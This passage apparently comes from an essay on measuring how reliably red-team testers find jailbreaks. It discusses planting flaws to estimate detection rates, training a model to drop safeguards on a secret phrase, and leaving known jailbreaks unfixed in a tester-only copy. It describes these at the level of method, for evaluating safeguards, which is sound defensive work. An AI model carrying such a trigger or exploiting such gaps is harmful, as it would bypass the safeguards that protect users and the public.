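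To measure detection, the planted flaw has to be about as hard to find as the real one, whereas the easiest flaw is best for attracting testers. One planted flaw is enough to attract testers, but measuring the detection rate takes more. Suppose an organiser plants ten flaws as hard to find as the real one, and testers find nine. The best estimate is that they would find an existing real flaw 90% of the time, so if they report none, the chance that one exists falls from 50% to 9%. But finding nine out of ten is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%, which would leave a 31% chance. If the organiser had planted only one flaw and testers had found it, the result would be consistent with almost any detection rate.

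### Making a planted jailbreak resemble a natural one

It is difficult to plant a software flaw that is as hard to find as a natural one, and jailbreaks add a further problem. A natural jailbreak exploits a gap that the developer didn't know about, and testers find such gaps by following hints in how the model behaves. A developer could train a model to drop its safeguards when it sees a secret phrase, but no such hints would lead to the phrase, so testers who are excellent at finding natural jailbreaks might still miss it for years. Weakening the safeguards on one topic would look more natural, but testers might find that too easily.

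A more realistic choice is a jailbreak that somebody has already found. The Astra card describes checking new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing, so OpenAI has a supply of them. A developer could leave one unfixed in a copy of the model that only testers can use, and see whether a new group finds it. OpenAI has tested AI systems with a related method. Six tasks in the GPT-5.5 card measure whether a model can rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real OpenAI experiments, without hints about what to look for.

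A detection rate based on old jailbreaks is best treated as an upper limit on the rate for undiscovered ones. Old jailbreaks have all been found before, so as a group they are probably easier to find than those that remain, and experienced testers may already know the techniques. Several may also depend on the same idea, so finding five of them could amount to a single success. If testers miss most of the old jailbreaks, their failure to report new ones is very weak evidence that the model has none, but finding all the old ones wouldn't show that the model has no others.

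Planting a universal jailbreak that works on real biological questions would also be unsafe, because whoever found it would get dangerous answers. The organiser could instead tell the model to refuse a set of harmless questions and use those, but the specialised safeguards for biology might not respond to them. The test would then measure how well people search for a different kind of flaw.
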